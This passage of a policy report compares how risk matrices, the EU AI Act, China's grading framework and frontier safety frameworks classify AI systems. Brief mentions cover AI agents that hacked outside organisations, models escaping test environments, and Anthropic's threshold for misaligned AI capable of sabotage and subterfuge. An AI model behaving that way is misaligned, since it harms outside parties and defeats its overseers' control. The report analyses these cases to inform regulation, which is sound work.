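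The pattern could also disappear quickly, because a developer that releases its best model to everyone moves that model from (4,1) to (4,4) in a day. Autonomy and tool access are more likely to rise together, since an agent that works unattended for hours is of limited use if it can't act on anything. In a passage quoted by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful when the two scores are positively correlated. A matrix of autonomy against tool access is therefore probably safer than one of capability against breadth. A company with an inventory of scored systems can calculate the correlations before choosing which pairs to put in a matrix.

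### Thirty papers on oil and gas

To find out whether engineers make these mistakes in practice, Thomas and colleagues searched OnePetro, a library of petroleum-engineering papers, for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers. They removed 120 published before 2000, then kept only those that recommended matrices as best practice and included a matrix. That left 68 papers, or 30 after they removed those that repeated the same example.

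The matrices in all 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's requirements. In eight, a rare and catastrophic event could be rated yellow while events with a smaller expected loss were rated red. Definitions also varied: "frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another. Five papers gave the worst outcomes the lowest numbers, and the rest gave them the highest. When the scores are multiplied, this choice can change which risk ranks first, as in the drilling example, where it moves the blowout from last place to first.

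The boundaries between categories can also change how a matrix ranks risks. Thomas and colleagues varied the width of the bands in the drilling matrix, one axis at a time, with the categories numbered in both ascending and descending order. The ranking of the three outcomes changed in three of these four set-ups.

Their evidence that people avoid the ends of a scale is weaker. In the six papers with enough data, 83% of the probability scores and 52% of the consequence scores were in the middle of the scale. If assessors spread their scores evenly over five levels, 60% would fall in the middle three, so only the figure for probability suggests a bias.

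The review shows that published matrices are often inconsistent, but it doesn't measure how much this worsened the companies' decisions. Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, but they accept that a matrix may be better than nothing because it gets people to discuss risks. A later paper, *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, reports two online experiments on how well people understand them, with 2,699 participants in total. Matrices were not always better than plain text. When the scales were not linear, people understood the matrix better if the axis labels increased by a constant factor.

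Of the 24 problems on Krisper's list, four arise when people choose the factors, eight when they rate them, four when they combine the ratings, six when they rank the results and two when they act on them. Some, such as arbitrary thresholds and arithmetic on ordinal scores, are familiar from other rules. Others apply to any method. Krisper accepts, for example, that a quantitative analysis can also leave out an important factor, and that years may pass before anyone finds out whether an assessment was right.

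Krisper would replace matrices with simulation. Assessors would estimate a range for each quantity, simulate many possible outcomes and compare the resulting distribution of losses with what the organisation is willing to tolerate. Krisper's research group was developing a method of this kind. The approach suits an agent that pays invoices, because the company can count the errors. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the ranges would come from the same experts who would otherwise have chosen the colours, although a wide range, unlike a colour, would show how unsure they are.

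### How to design a better matrix

Cox concludes that risk matrices should be "used with caution, and only with careful explanations of ...". Vatanpour and colleagues similarly want matrices to inform decisions but not determine them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool that helps people decide which issues to treat first. Tiering relies more heavily on the matrix, because the colour determines the duties and nobody has to look at the case again.

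Logarithmic scales, on which each band covers, say, ten times the range of the one below, can improve a matrix. If both axes use the same factor, lines of equal risk become straight diagonals, and the cells along each diagonal have about the same risk. *Improving risk matrices* (2012) describes a matrix of this kind and finds that it reduces some of the known limitations. The lowest bands are still a problem if they extend to zero.

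Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015) also discusses how to scale the categories. Duijm says the colours should reflect an explicit definition of risk, including whether the organisation considers one accident with a hundred deaths worse than a hundred accidents with one death each. When assessors have numbers for both likelihood and consequence, Duijm suggests plotting them on continuous scales, which avoids grouping different risks into one cell.

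Weather forecasters have developed risk matrices further, because they can check their warnings against what happens. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) propose a scheme developed at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. Their example is a warning service for heavy rain in Sydney. The matrix has columns for more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres of rain in a day, and its rows are probability ranges divided at 10%, 40% and 70%. The forecaster estimates the probability of exceeding each amount and marks the matching cell in each column. The service then issues the highest warning level among the marked cells.

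The columns overlap on purpose, since rain above 200 millimetres also counts as rain above 100. If the columns were separate, a forecaster who gave a 9% chance to each of moderate, severe and extreme rain would issue no warning, because every column would be below 10%, although the chance of at least moderate rain would be 27%. An 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse would produce a yellow warning. Overlapping columns prevent the lower risk from getting a warning when the higher one gets none. People assessing AI systems could do the same by estimating the chance of damage above €1 million, above €100 million and so on, instead of choosing one cell for a system that could cause any of these.

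Taggart and Wilke also require that a warning level never falls when likelihood or severity rises, and that the left column and bottom row always mean no warning. The UK Met Office's matrix has yellow cells in its bottom row. Taken literally, these would mean a permanent yellow warning, because there is always some chance of severe weather, but the Met Office's forecasters don't read the matrix that way.

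The most original part of the scheme is a family of scores for checking forecasts afterwards. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities and following the rules. For example, suppose a service should warn whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%, and it gets nine penalty points for a missed flood and one for a false alarm. If the probability of a flood is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p points for warning and 9p for staying silent, so warning has the lower expected penalty exactly when p is above 10%. A company could score its assessors this way on common agent errors, though not on catastrophes.

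### Two tables with more than two inputs

Carmakers use a table with three inputs to decide how carefully they must develop a part. Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for vehicle electronics, they rate each hazard on severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4, for how often a car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that drivers could hardly prevent the accident). The table gives the same result as adding the three numbers, as Krisper explains:

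| Sum | Level | Combinations, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM (ordinary quality management) | 18 |
| 7 | A | 8 |
| 8 | B | 6 |
| 9 | C | 3 |
| 10 | D (strictest) | 1 |

Adding is reasonable here because, according to Krisper, all three scales are logarithmic. A one-point change also never moves a hazard by more than one level.

Assessors can still disagree about the inputs. The standard's examples for an exposure of 2 include situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, while those for a 3 include situations that an average driver meets once a month or more. A situation that occurs six times a year could be scored as either. Assessors may also measure exposure by share of driving time instead of by frequency, which can change the score. Krisper estimates that moving from D to C halves the development effort, so a carmaker has a strong reason to choose whichever measure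 gives the lower score.

Computer security has a table that doesn't use numbers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019 to help organisations decide which software flaws to fix first, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later adapted it. CISA's version is a decision tree with four questions. Are attackers already exploiting the flaw, has someone only published a demonstration, or neither? Can attackers automate the attack? Would an attack give them partial or total control of the software? Would the effect on the organisation's work and the public's well-being be low, medium or high?

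The questions have 36 possible sets of answers (3 × 2 × 2 × 3), and each set leads to one of four instructions, from "Track" (fix it in the normal update cycle) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). Only flaws that attackers are already exploiting can reach "Act". Anyone who disagrees with an instruction can find the answers that led to it, and CISA can change one outcome without affecting the other 35. Changing a weight in a weighted sum could change the outcome for many flaws at once. But the tree's outcomes are still matters of judgement, and a branch can be wrong for years if few cases go through it.

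### Filling in 256 cells

Each of these tables has only 36 combinations, few enough for a committee to discuss one by one. The four AI dimensions have 256 combinations, which would fill sixteen 4×4 grids. At ten minutes per cell, a committee would need about 43 hours, and by the end its members would probably have forgotten how they treated similar cases at the start.

The regulator has much less work if higher scores never lower the tier, the same condition Taggart and Wilke set for warnings. Once the regulator puts the plant agent (2,3,1,4) in the top tier, every system that scores at least as high on all four dimensions must be there too, which settles 24 cells. Keeping the sealed researcher (4,4,1,1) out settles 16, because no system with equal or lower scores on every dimension can be in the tier either.

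A regulator can therefore define the tier by listing only the lowest combinations of scores that belong in it. Three combinations, (3,1,2,1), (1,3,1,3) and (1,1,4,1), are enough to cover the pathways of misuse, agent harm and slow influence. Together they put 160 of the 256 cells in the tier, and each is a disputable claim about a specific kind of system. They work like the minimal cut sets in a fault tree, with minimum scores in place of basic events.

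Cox's results are another reason to keep the pathways separate. If harm were the product of all four dimensions, no cell with a 1 on any dimension could be red. This would exclude 175 of the 256 cells from red, including the plant agent's.

Another shortcut is to chain small matrices together. A regulator could combine capability and breadth in one 4×4 table, autonomy and tools in another, and the two results in a third, which makes 48 cells instead of 256. But each table compresses the range again, and dimensions in different tables interact only through the combined ratings. Suppose two agents both score 3 for autonomy, 1 for breadth and 3 for tools, but one scores 1 for capability and the other scores 4. If the first table gives the lowest rating to any system with almost no users, both agents end up in the same tier, although one of them may have expert hacking skills and access to a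 company's network. The regulator would need another table for capability and tools to tell them apart.

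## How the EU AI Act combines its criteria, and China's grading compared

The EU AI Act combines several criteria without a grid or formula, and it does so differently for models and for systems. A model is the trained component that produces the answers. It becomes part of a system when someone adds what people need to use it, such as a chat window or access to a company's files. The Act sorts systems mainly by their purpose, and general-purpose models by their capabilities and impact.

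### Two routes to high risk

A system can become high-risk under Article 6 in either of two ways. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026.

The product route is for AI in goods that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. To be high-risk under this route, a system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an assessment by an independent body before it goes on sale.

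The list route covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that filters job applications and software that rates people's creditworthiness.

Neither route uses a score for capability, autonomy, breadth or tool access, so two identical agents can end up in different tiers. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it doesn't list chemical plants. If the plant agent opened valves at a waterworks, and a failure could endanger people, it would be high-risk. In a chemical plant, the same agent is high-risk only if it qualifies through the product route.

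A list of uses still has practical advantages. A company can often tell from a product's purpose whether the law applies, before measuring anything. The high tier also stays fairly small. According to the European Commission, the estimate when it prepared the Act was that 85% of AI systems would have no obligations.

### An exemption and its override

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not in the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Any one of four conditions is enough: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

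In recruitment, for example, a program that converts CVs to a standard layout probably performs a narrow procedural task, and one that translates them probably does preparatory work. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them. If the translation program also predicted which applicants would work hardest, it would be high-risk even if a manager made the final choice.

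The whole of Article 6 fits on one line:

high-risk = (covered product AND outside assessment) OR (listed use AND (profiling OR no exemption)).

The exemption lets a system's small role in a decision compensate for the decision's importance, unless the system profiles people. This is more precise than a sum, in which a small role would lower the total by the same amount whether or not the system profiled anyone.

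However, the company that sells the system decides whether the exemption applies. It must register the system and document its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see. A wrong exemption may therefore go unnoticed until an authority checks.

In July 2026, legislators added a similar exception and override to the product route (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). AI used in a product only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also no longer qualifies under this route if it needs an outside assessment only because of issues such as radio interference.

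### Eleven criteria for changing the list

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III without a new law, but only if the use is in one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the systems already listed. An agent that trades shares for a bank would probably not qualify, however dangerous it was, because none of the areas covers trading.

The Commission has to consider eleven criteria when it judges the risk. They include how widely people use the system, how autonomously it acts and whether a person can override it, how sensitive its data are, what harm it has already done, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. The criteria cover autonomy and breadth but don't name capability or tool access. One criterion, the size and likelihood of the system's benefits, counts against adding a use.

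Article 7 doesn't give weights for these criteria or specify which of the listed systems a new use must be compared with. Suppose the Commission could score risk from 0 to 10, and the existing uses ranged from 3 to 9 with an average of 6. A new use scoring 4 would qualify if compared with the mildest existing use, but not if compared with the average. If the mildest use is the standard, each mild addition makes later additions easier.

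Removing a use from the list also requires two conditions. The use must no longer pose a significant risk, and its removal must not reduce the overall level of protection. The second condition may make removal difficult, because removing almost any use reduces someone's protection.

### Capabilities or a Commission decision

General-purpose models have their own top tier, for models "with systemic risk". Developers of models in this tier have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

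High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That total includes the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data (Recital 111).

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the developer to argue at the same time that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If the arguments don't convince the Commission, the model stays in the tier. The threshold therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows more about the model than the Commission does.

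The definition changes as the most advanced models improve, but the threshold stays at 10²⁵ operations until the Commission changes it. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed it, even though Grok 4 used about 25 times as much in 2025 and is no longer among the leading models. The Future of Life Institute mentions estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, but the drafters expected this tier's safety rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

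The Commission can raise the threshold. Doing so would remove older and smaller models from the tier, including some whose capabilities have not become less dangerous. A biological model that could help design a virus in 2025 can still do so in 2027, even if the best models are far ahead of it. This is a problem with defining danger by rank, as the Basel Committee does for banks.

### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

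If a model doesn't have high-impact capabilities, or nobody has established that it does, the Commission can still designate it. It must then take into account seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute publishes in full:

| Criterion | What the Commission considers | Main dimension |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Capability |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | Capability |
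| (c) | Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | Capability |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Capability |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it has access to | Capability, autonomy, tool access |
| (f) | High impact on the EU market due to reach, presumed from 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Breadth |
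| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Breadth |

The criteria cover all four dimensions, but capability dominates. The first three criteria are closely related, because a developer that doubles either the parameters or the training data roughly doubles the compute. If the Commission counted how many criteria a model met, a large model could get three points for nearly the same property.

Recital 111, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces, calls for "an overall assessment of the criteria" rather than a count of those met, and neither the recital nor the annex assigns weights. Suppose one model is unremarkable but has 40 million users, while another has 300 users, all of them laboratories, and is very good at designing biological sequences. The criteria conflict here, and the text has no rule for which model the Commission should designate first.

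Dawes's comparison of expert judgement with simple sums gives reason to worry about this. But an official who looks at the whole model can account for how autonomy and tools interact, which a sum can't. There should also be few enough cases for the Commission to examine each one carefully, and it must give reasons that a court can review. The weakness is that a developer can't predict the result.

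When a model reaches 10,000 business users, the Commission presumes only that it meets criterion (f), and still has to weigh the other six before deciding whether the model belongs in the tier. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so a popular model could quickly reach 10,000, or about one in 3,000. The Digital Markets Act uses the same number, but only together with its other thresholds.

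The Commission could make the assessment more predictable by specifying and updating the criteria, as Article 52 allows. However, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that an internal document gave low priority to rules on the criteria for designating models.

### Is reach enough by itself?

Could the Commission put a model in the top tier only because a great many people use it? Different parts of the Act support different answers. The argument that it could goes like this:

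1. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities "or an impact" are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.
2. Two of the seven criteria in Annex XIII concern reach.
3. Recital 111 refers to high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".
4. The Commission can therefore designate a widely used model that is far behind the frontier.

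The opposing argument begins with the definition of systemic risk:

1. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
2. Those capabilities match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
3. A model far behind the frontier doesn't have them.
4. It therefore poses no systemic risk in the legal sense, and the Commission can't put it in the tier however many people use it.

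The recital joins capability and reach with OR. The definition requires capability AND a significant impact on the EU market, which may come from reach or from harm to things such as public health and security. The model underlying the mass chatbot has huge reach but modest capabilities, so it qualifies under the recital but not under the definition.

The recital is a weak basis for the first argument. Under EU case law, a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. The sentence containing "or" also begins by attributing systemic risks to particularly high capabilities, so the recital doesn't clearly support either side. Including reach among the criteria makes it relevant but doesn't show that it is sufficient.

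But if every model in the tier must have high-impact capabilities, as the second argument holds, then the first condition in Article 51 already covers all of them, and the words "or an impact" in the other condition seem to add nothing. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect. A possible answer is that the Commission's power is still useful when a model's capabilities are uncertain and its reach makes it risky to wait for better evidence.

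The Commission's summaries are closer to the recital. Its overview of the Act says that models could carry systemic risks if they are "very capable or widely used" (European Commission). An earlier set of Commission answers also includes both the most advanced models and others with an equivalent impact. The Future of Life Institute takes the narrower view that the risk must be specific to frontier capabilities.

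The Joint Research Centre's study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, concludes that considering reach is legally feasible. It quotes Article 3(65) as part of its evidence, emphasizing the mention of reach, but its legal discussion does not address the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The study proposes reach only as one criterion among several, and warns that a test based on reach alone could burden more companies and distract from the most capable models.

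Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). Until it does, a designation based on user numbers alone would be easy to challenge. The Commission would have a stronger case if it also showed that the model was near the frontier, or that its effects were as serious as those of a frontier model.

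### Counting a model's users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot, but not those who only read an article it wrote. If these readers counted, nearly everyone on the internet would be within reach of every major model.

The study proposes that companies report each month how many registered users sent a model more than N requests. For services without registration, they would count IP addresses, which is less accurate because one person may use several. N should be above 1 to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

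Reach is harder to count when other companies build a model into their own products through an API, a connection between programs. Suppose a developer's chatbot has 2 million users in the EU, and 5,000 businesses also use the model through the API. One of them runs a homework app with 4 million users. The developer counts each business as one user, so its records show a reach of 2,005,000. The study proposes that the app's maker report its users too, which brings the total to 6,005,000. A few people will be counted twice, but this should make little difference, according to the study.

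This model would not meet the presumption in criterion (f), because it has half the required business users. The Commission could still consider its 6 million individual users under criterion (g), for which the annex sets no threshold.

The study rejects public indicators such as downloads and online searches, because they measure popularity and can't show how many people use a model in a given month. Surveys wouldn't work well either, because the Act regulates models rather than the products that contain them, and few people know which version of a model they are using. Regulating individual models could also be a problem for the study's own method, since a developer with 6 million users spread over three versions might report 2 million for each.

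Two thresholds would be needed. Companies with more than a few thousand users would have to report, which the study expects would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would affect a model's tier only once the model had millions of users. Nobody yet knows exactly where to set them, because there are hardly any public figures for the EU, so the study suggests collecting reports for several months before fixing the thresholds. It does not settle whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

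### Would the duties help?

Putting a widely used model in the top tier is useful only if the tier's duties reduce the harm the model does. The study compared those duties with the harms that come from wide use, using the third draft of the code of practice that developers can follow. The drafters singled out four risks because they all came from frontier capabilities. They put bias and harm to democratic processes only on a secondary list.

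Some duties, such as protecting the model from theft, would be of little use for the mass chatbot because they would not reduce bias in its answers. But the study found most duties general enough to cover risks from wide reach, since a developer can test for bias and report the results in the same document as its tests for dangerous capabilities.

Supervision would also be harder, because the regulator would need people who understand political bias as well as people who understand cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

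### Autonomy and tools

The European Commission writes in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when the Commission decides whether to designate the model, although it describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

The Commission probably uses "decisive" to mean that autonomy or tools can settle a case the other criteria leave open, which fits better with an overall assessment. The word could also mean that autonomy alone is enough, but then Annex XIII would contain an any-one rule, and a weak model that can run unattended for days would qualify.

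A more basic difficulty is that autonomy and tool access depend largely on the system a model is used in. The same model might answer questions in one company's chat window and transfer money without supervision in another's accounts department, and its developer may not know about either use. The Commission can test how well a model works alone and how well it uses tools, but those tests don't show what any customer has allowed it to do.

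Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act recognises systemic risk in models, but because of this separation, the systems where the harm happens may escape close oversight unless they have a listed high-risk use. The office assistant is an example, because general office work is not in Annex III. If its model is in the top tier, the model's developer must consider such uses in its risk assessment, but the company that chose the assistant's permissions may have few duties.

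Carey also criticises the change from several tiers for systems to only two for models, with or without systemic risk, because it gives up the idea that duties should grow with risk. A model just over the boundary has the same basic duties as the most dangerous one. However, with two tiers the regulator has only one boundary to defend, which matters when the criteria have no weights.

### The Act in December 2026

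The rules for models already apply, while the duties for high-risk systems are still some way off. Legislators postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission gives the current dates:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce them | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
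| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus left the criteria in Article 51 as they were, including the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Guidance on high-risk systems is late too. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, but the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May. They contain examples of systems that should and should not be classified as high-risk, and they will not be binding even in their final form. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

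The European Commission's AI Office can now demand information about AI models, test them, require safeguards and have them withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers when those aren't enough.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, but doesn't settle how to weigh the criteria in Annex XIII. A company gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, but in urgent cases the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

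The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. It has not announced any designation under Annex XIII in its overview of the Act or in its August statement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). As far as is publicly known, models enter the tier through their capabilities, mostly by meeting the compute threshold. The annex also includes autonomy, tools and reach, but compute, a single indicator of capability, has probably determined nearly all classifications so far.

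Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that, in a first test of the Commission's powers, the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. One question is whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If the Act doesn't apply until a developer puts a model on the market, low breadth exempts systems like the lab model before anyone considers their capability.

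### China's five levels

China takes a different approach. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document released on 15 September 2025, combines an AI application's purpose, capability and scale into a single grade. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), two bodies under the country's internet regulator published the framework. One of them, TC260, writes many of China's technical standards for AI.

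SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists three factors for grading: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. Together they determine one of five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious.

Scenario roughly corresponds to the EU's lists of uses, intelligence to capability, and scale to breadth. Autonomy and tool access are not separate factors, although a regulator might consider them under intelligence or scenario.

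Neither account of the framework specifies how the three factors combine. Sheehan and Singer call the grading system "relatively high-level". Ten days after the framework appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. That standard would be the natural place for a combination rule, but neither account reports one.

The missing rule could change the result completely. Suppose a regulator scores each factor from 1 to 5 and gives the plant agent a 5 for scenario, because it controls a chemical plant, a 2 for intelligence and a 1 for scale:

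| Rule | Calculation | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | max(5, 2, 1) = 5 | Extremely serious |
| Average | (5 + 2 + 1) / 3 ≈ 2.7, rounded to 3 | Considerable |
| Lowest score | min(5, 2, 1) = 1 | Low |

Five levels leave more room for disagreement than the EU's two tiers for models, because a small change in the formula can move a system across any of four boundaries.

A single grade could still avoid the gap between models and systems that Carey describes. A regulator that considers purpose, capability and scale together can treat a powerful model in a power station differently from the same model in a game. Under the EU Act, the power station's software may be high-risk and its model may have systemic risk, but the law does not combine the two findings into a higher tier.

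The framework's drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt the grading to their own field. Health officials could then give more weight to the scenario, and internet regulators to scale. That is sensible if harm arises differently in each sector, but "major" might no longer mean the same in a hospital as in a bank. The details may also become binding fairly soon. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards and rules much faster than the United States does, and some standards for labelling AI-generated content, based on the framework's first version, were in force about a year after that version appeared.

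## How frontier safety frameworks set their levels

The companies that build the most advanced models also grade them under their own policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks. The companies test for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, whereas the EU relies mostly on training compute.

In most of these frameworks, the company lists the dangers it considers catastrophic, sets one or more capability thresholds for each, and names the safeguards that should apply once a model passes a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety arguments, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper describes the thresholds as capability levels that "would pose severe risk and require new robust mitigations".

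Under frontier safety frameworks, a model reaches a higher level if it crosses the threshold for any one danger. A model that could help start a pandemic isn't safer because it is bad at hacking, so there is no reason to let weakness in one area offset a dangerous ability in another. The threshold for a single danger often combines several conditions, however, and companies differ much more in how they combine these conditions than in how they combine dangers.

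### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as the newest in December. It has four thresholds:

| Danger | Trigger, in short | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | They can get the weapon AND use it |
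| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A well-funded team can use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists | The model covers every step, from design to release |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | An AI system could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Reliance AND access AND autonomy AND subterfuge |
| Automated research | AI replaces the company's researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Either one |

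A misaligned system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Each threshold has its own safeguards. The safeguards for known weapons include filters that block dangerous answers and controls on who may bypass the filters. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for threats from staff and AI systems.

Of these companies' thresholds, the one for misaligned AI comes closest to combining the four dimensions. It applies to systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and also have a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge. Access corresponds to tool access, and subterfuge is a capability. Reliance is related to breadth, but it depends on how much important work people give the system, so a hundred engineers using it at one AI company may matter more than a million people asking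 it for recipes.

The conditions also require different levels, extensive for access but only moderate for autonomy. Anthropic calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds, and this one depends partly on usage. An unchanged model could cross it if its developer gave it more of the company's work and wider permissions.

Of the five test systems, the lab model fails this test because it has no access to anything. The plant agent has access and autonomy, but it also fails because it is a weak model and sabotage in one chemical plant is unlikely to lead to a global catastrophe. That second result is reasonable for a policy about global catastrophes but would be a poor one for a regulator of chemical plants.

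### When has AI research doubled its speed?

The automated research threshold has the most detailed logic of the four. Anthropic will consider it met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would otherwise be, it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

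"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one year. If developers normally use 3 times as much compute each year and get 3 times as much out of it through better algorithms, their effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year. Two years of such growth multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means growth by a factor of about 81 in one year. Doubling the yearly factor from 9 to 18 would give only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

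The second case needs a judgement about causes, because a company may buy more chips, hire more people and automate more research in the same year. Anthropic asks only whether automation plausibly explains much of the acceleration, which is easier to answer than whether it definitely does. But the company still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and this gets harder as fewer people work without using it.

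### What follows when a model passes

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current policy lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt itself and a stricter set it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the stricter set because, if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

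Critics see this as a retreat. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right, but if a tier's duties depend on what competitors do, passing a threshold mainly obliges the company to explain itself in public.

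That makes outside review more important, and the trigger for it is an all-required rule. Anthropic must get a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The company decides whether both conditions hold. If it wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it may also skip the review most likely to find the mistake, much like the Canadian departments whose wrong answers exempt them from peer review. (The company's oversight trust can also request a review, and METR has examined parts of its reports several times this year.)

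### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI says High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones.

The company won't deploy models with High capability in even one field "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". If a model has Critical capability in even one field, the requirement already applies during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

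However, a High rating carries one of three sets of duties, depending on the field. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High for self-improvement needs only security controls, which protect it from theft. A model rated High for biology also needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. One rated High for cyber-attacks needs both, and probably safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses it widely in-house.

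Within a field, some thresholds can be met in more than one way. A model is Critical for biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to the right equipment. The second condition combines capability AND autonomy AND tools. The tools are hypothetical, though, so a model can meet this condition even if no customer has connected it to laboratory equipment.

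In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. The question became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" such capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Requiring safeguards when a company cannot rule out that a model has passed a threshold sets a much lower bar than requiring them when it concludes that the model has. If assessors think there is a 20% chance that the model has passed the threshold, a company following the first rule would add safeguards, while one that waits until this is more likely than not would do nothing. Anthropic cautiously introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. This caution seems right for a danger on the scale of a pandemic, although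 it means that some models will have safeguards they don't need.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without additional safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says they identify the threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". Again, a model needs to reach only one of these levels to warrant such measures.

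The company applies some safeguards before that point, as part of normal development. In April 2026 it also introduced "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. Both measures reduce the difference in treatment between nearly identical models on either side of the threshold.

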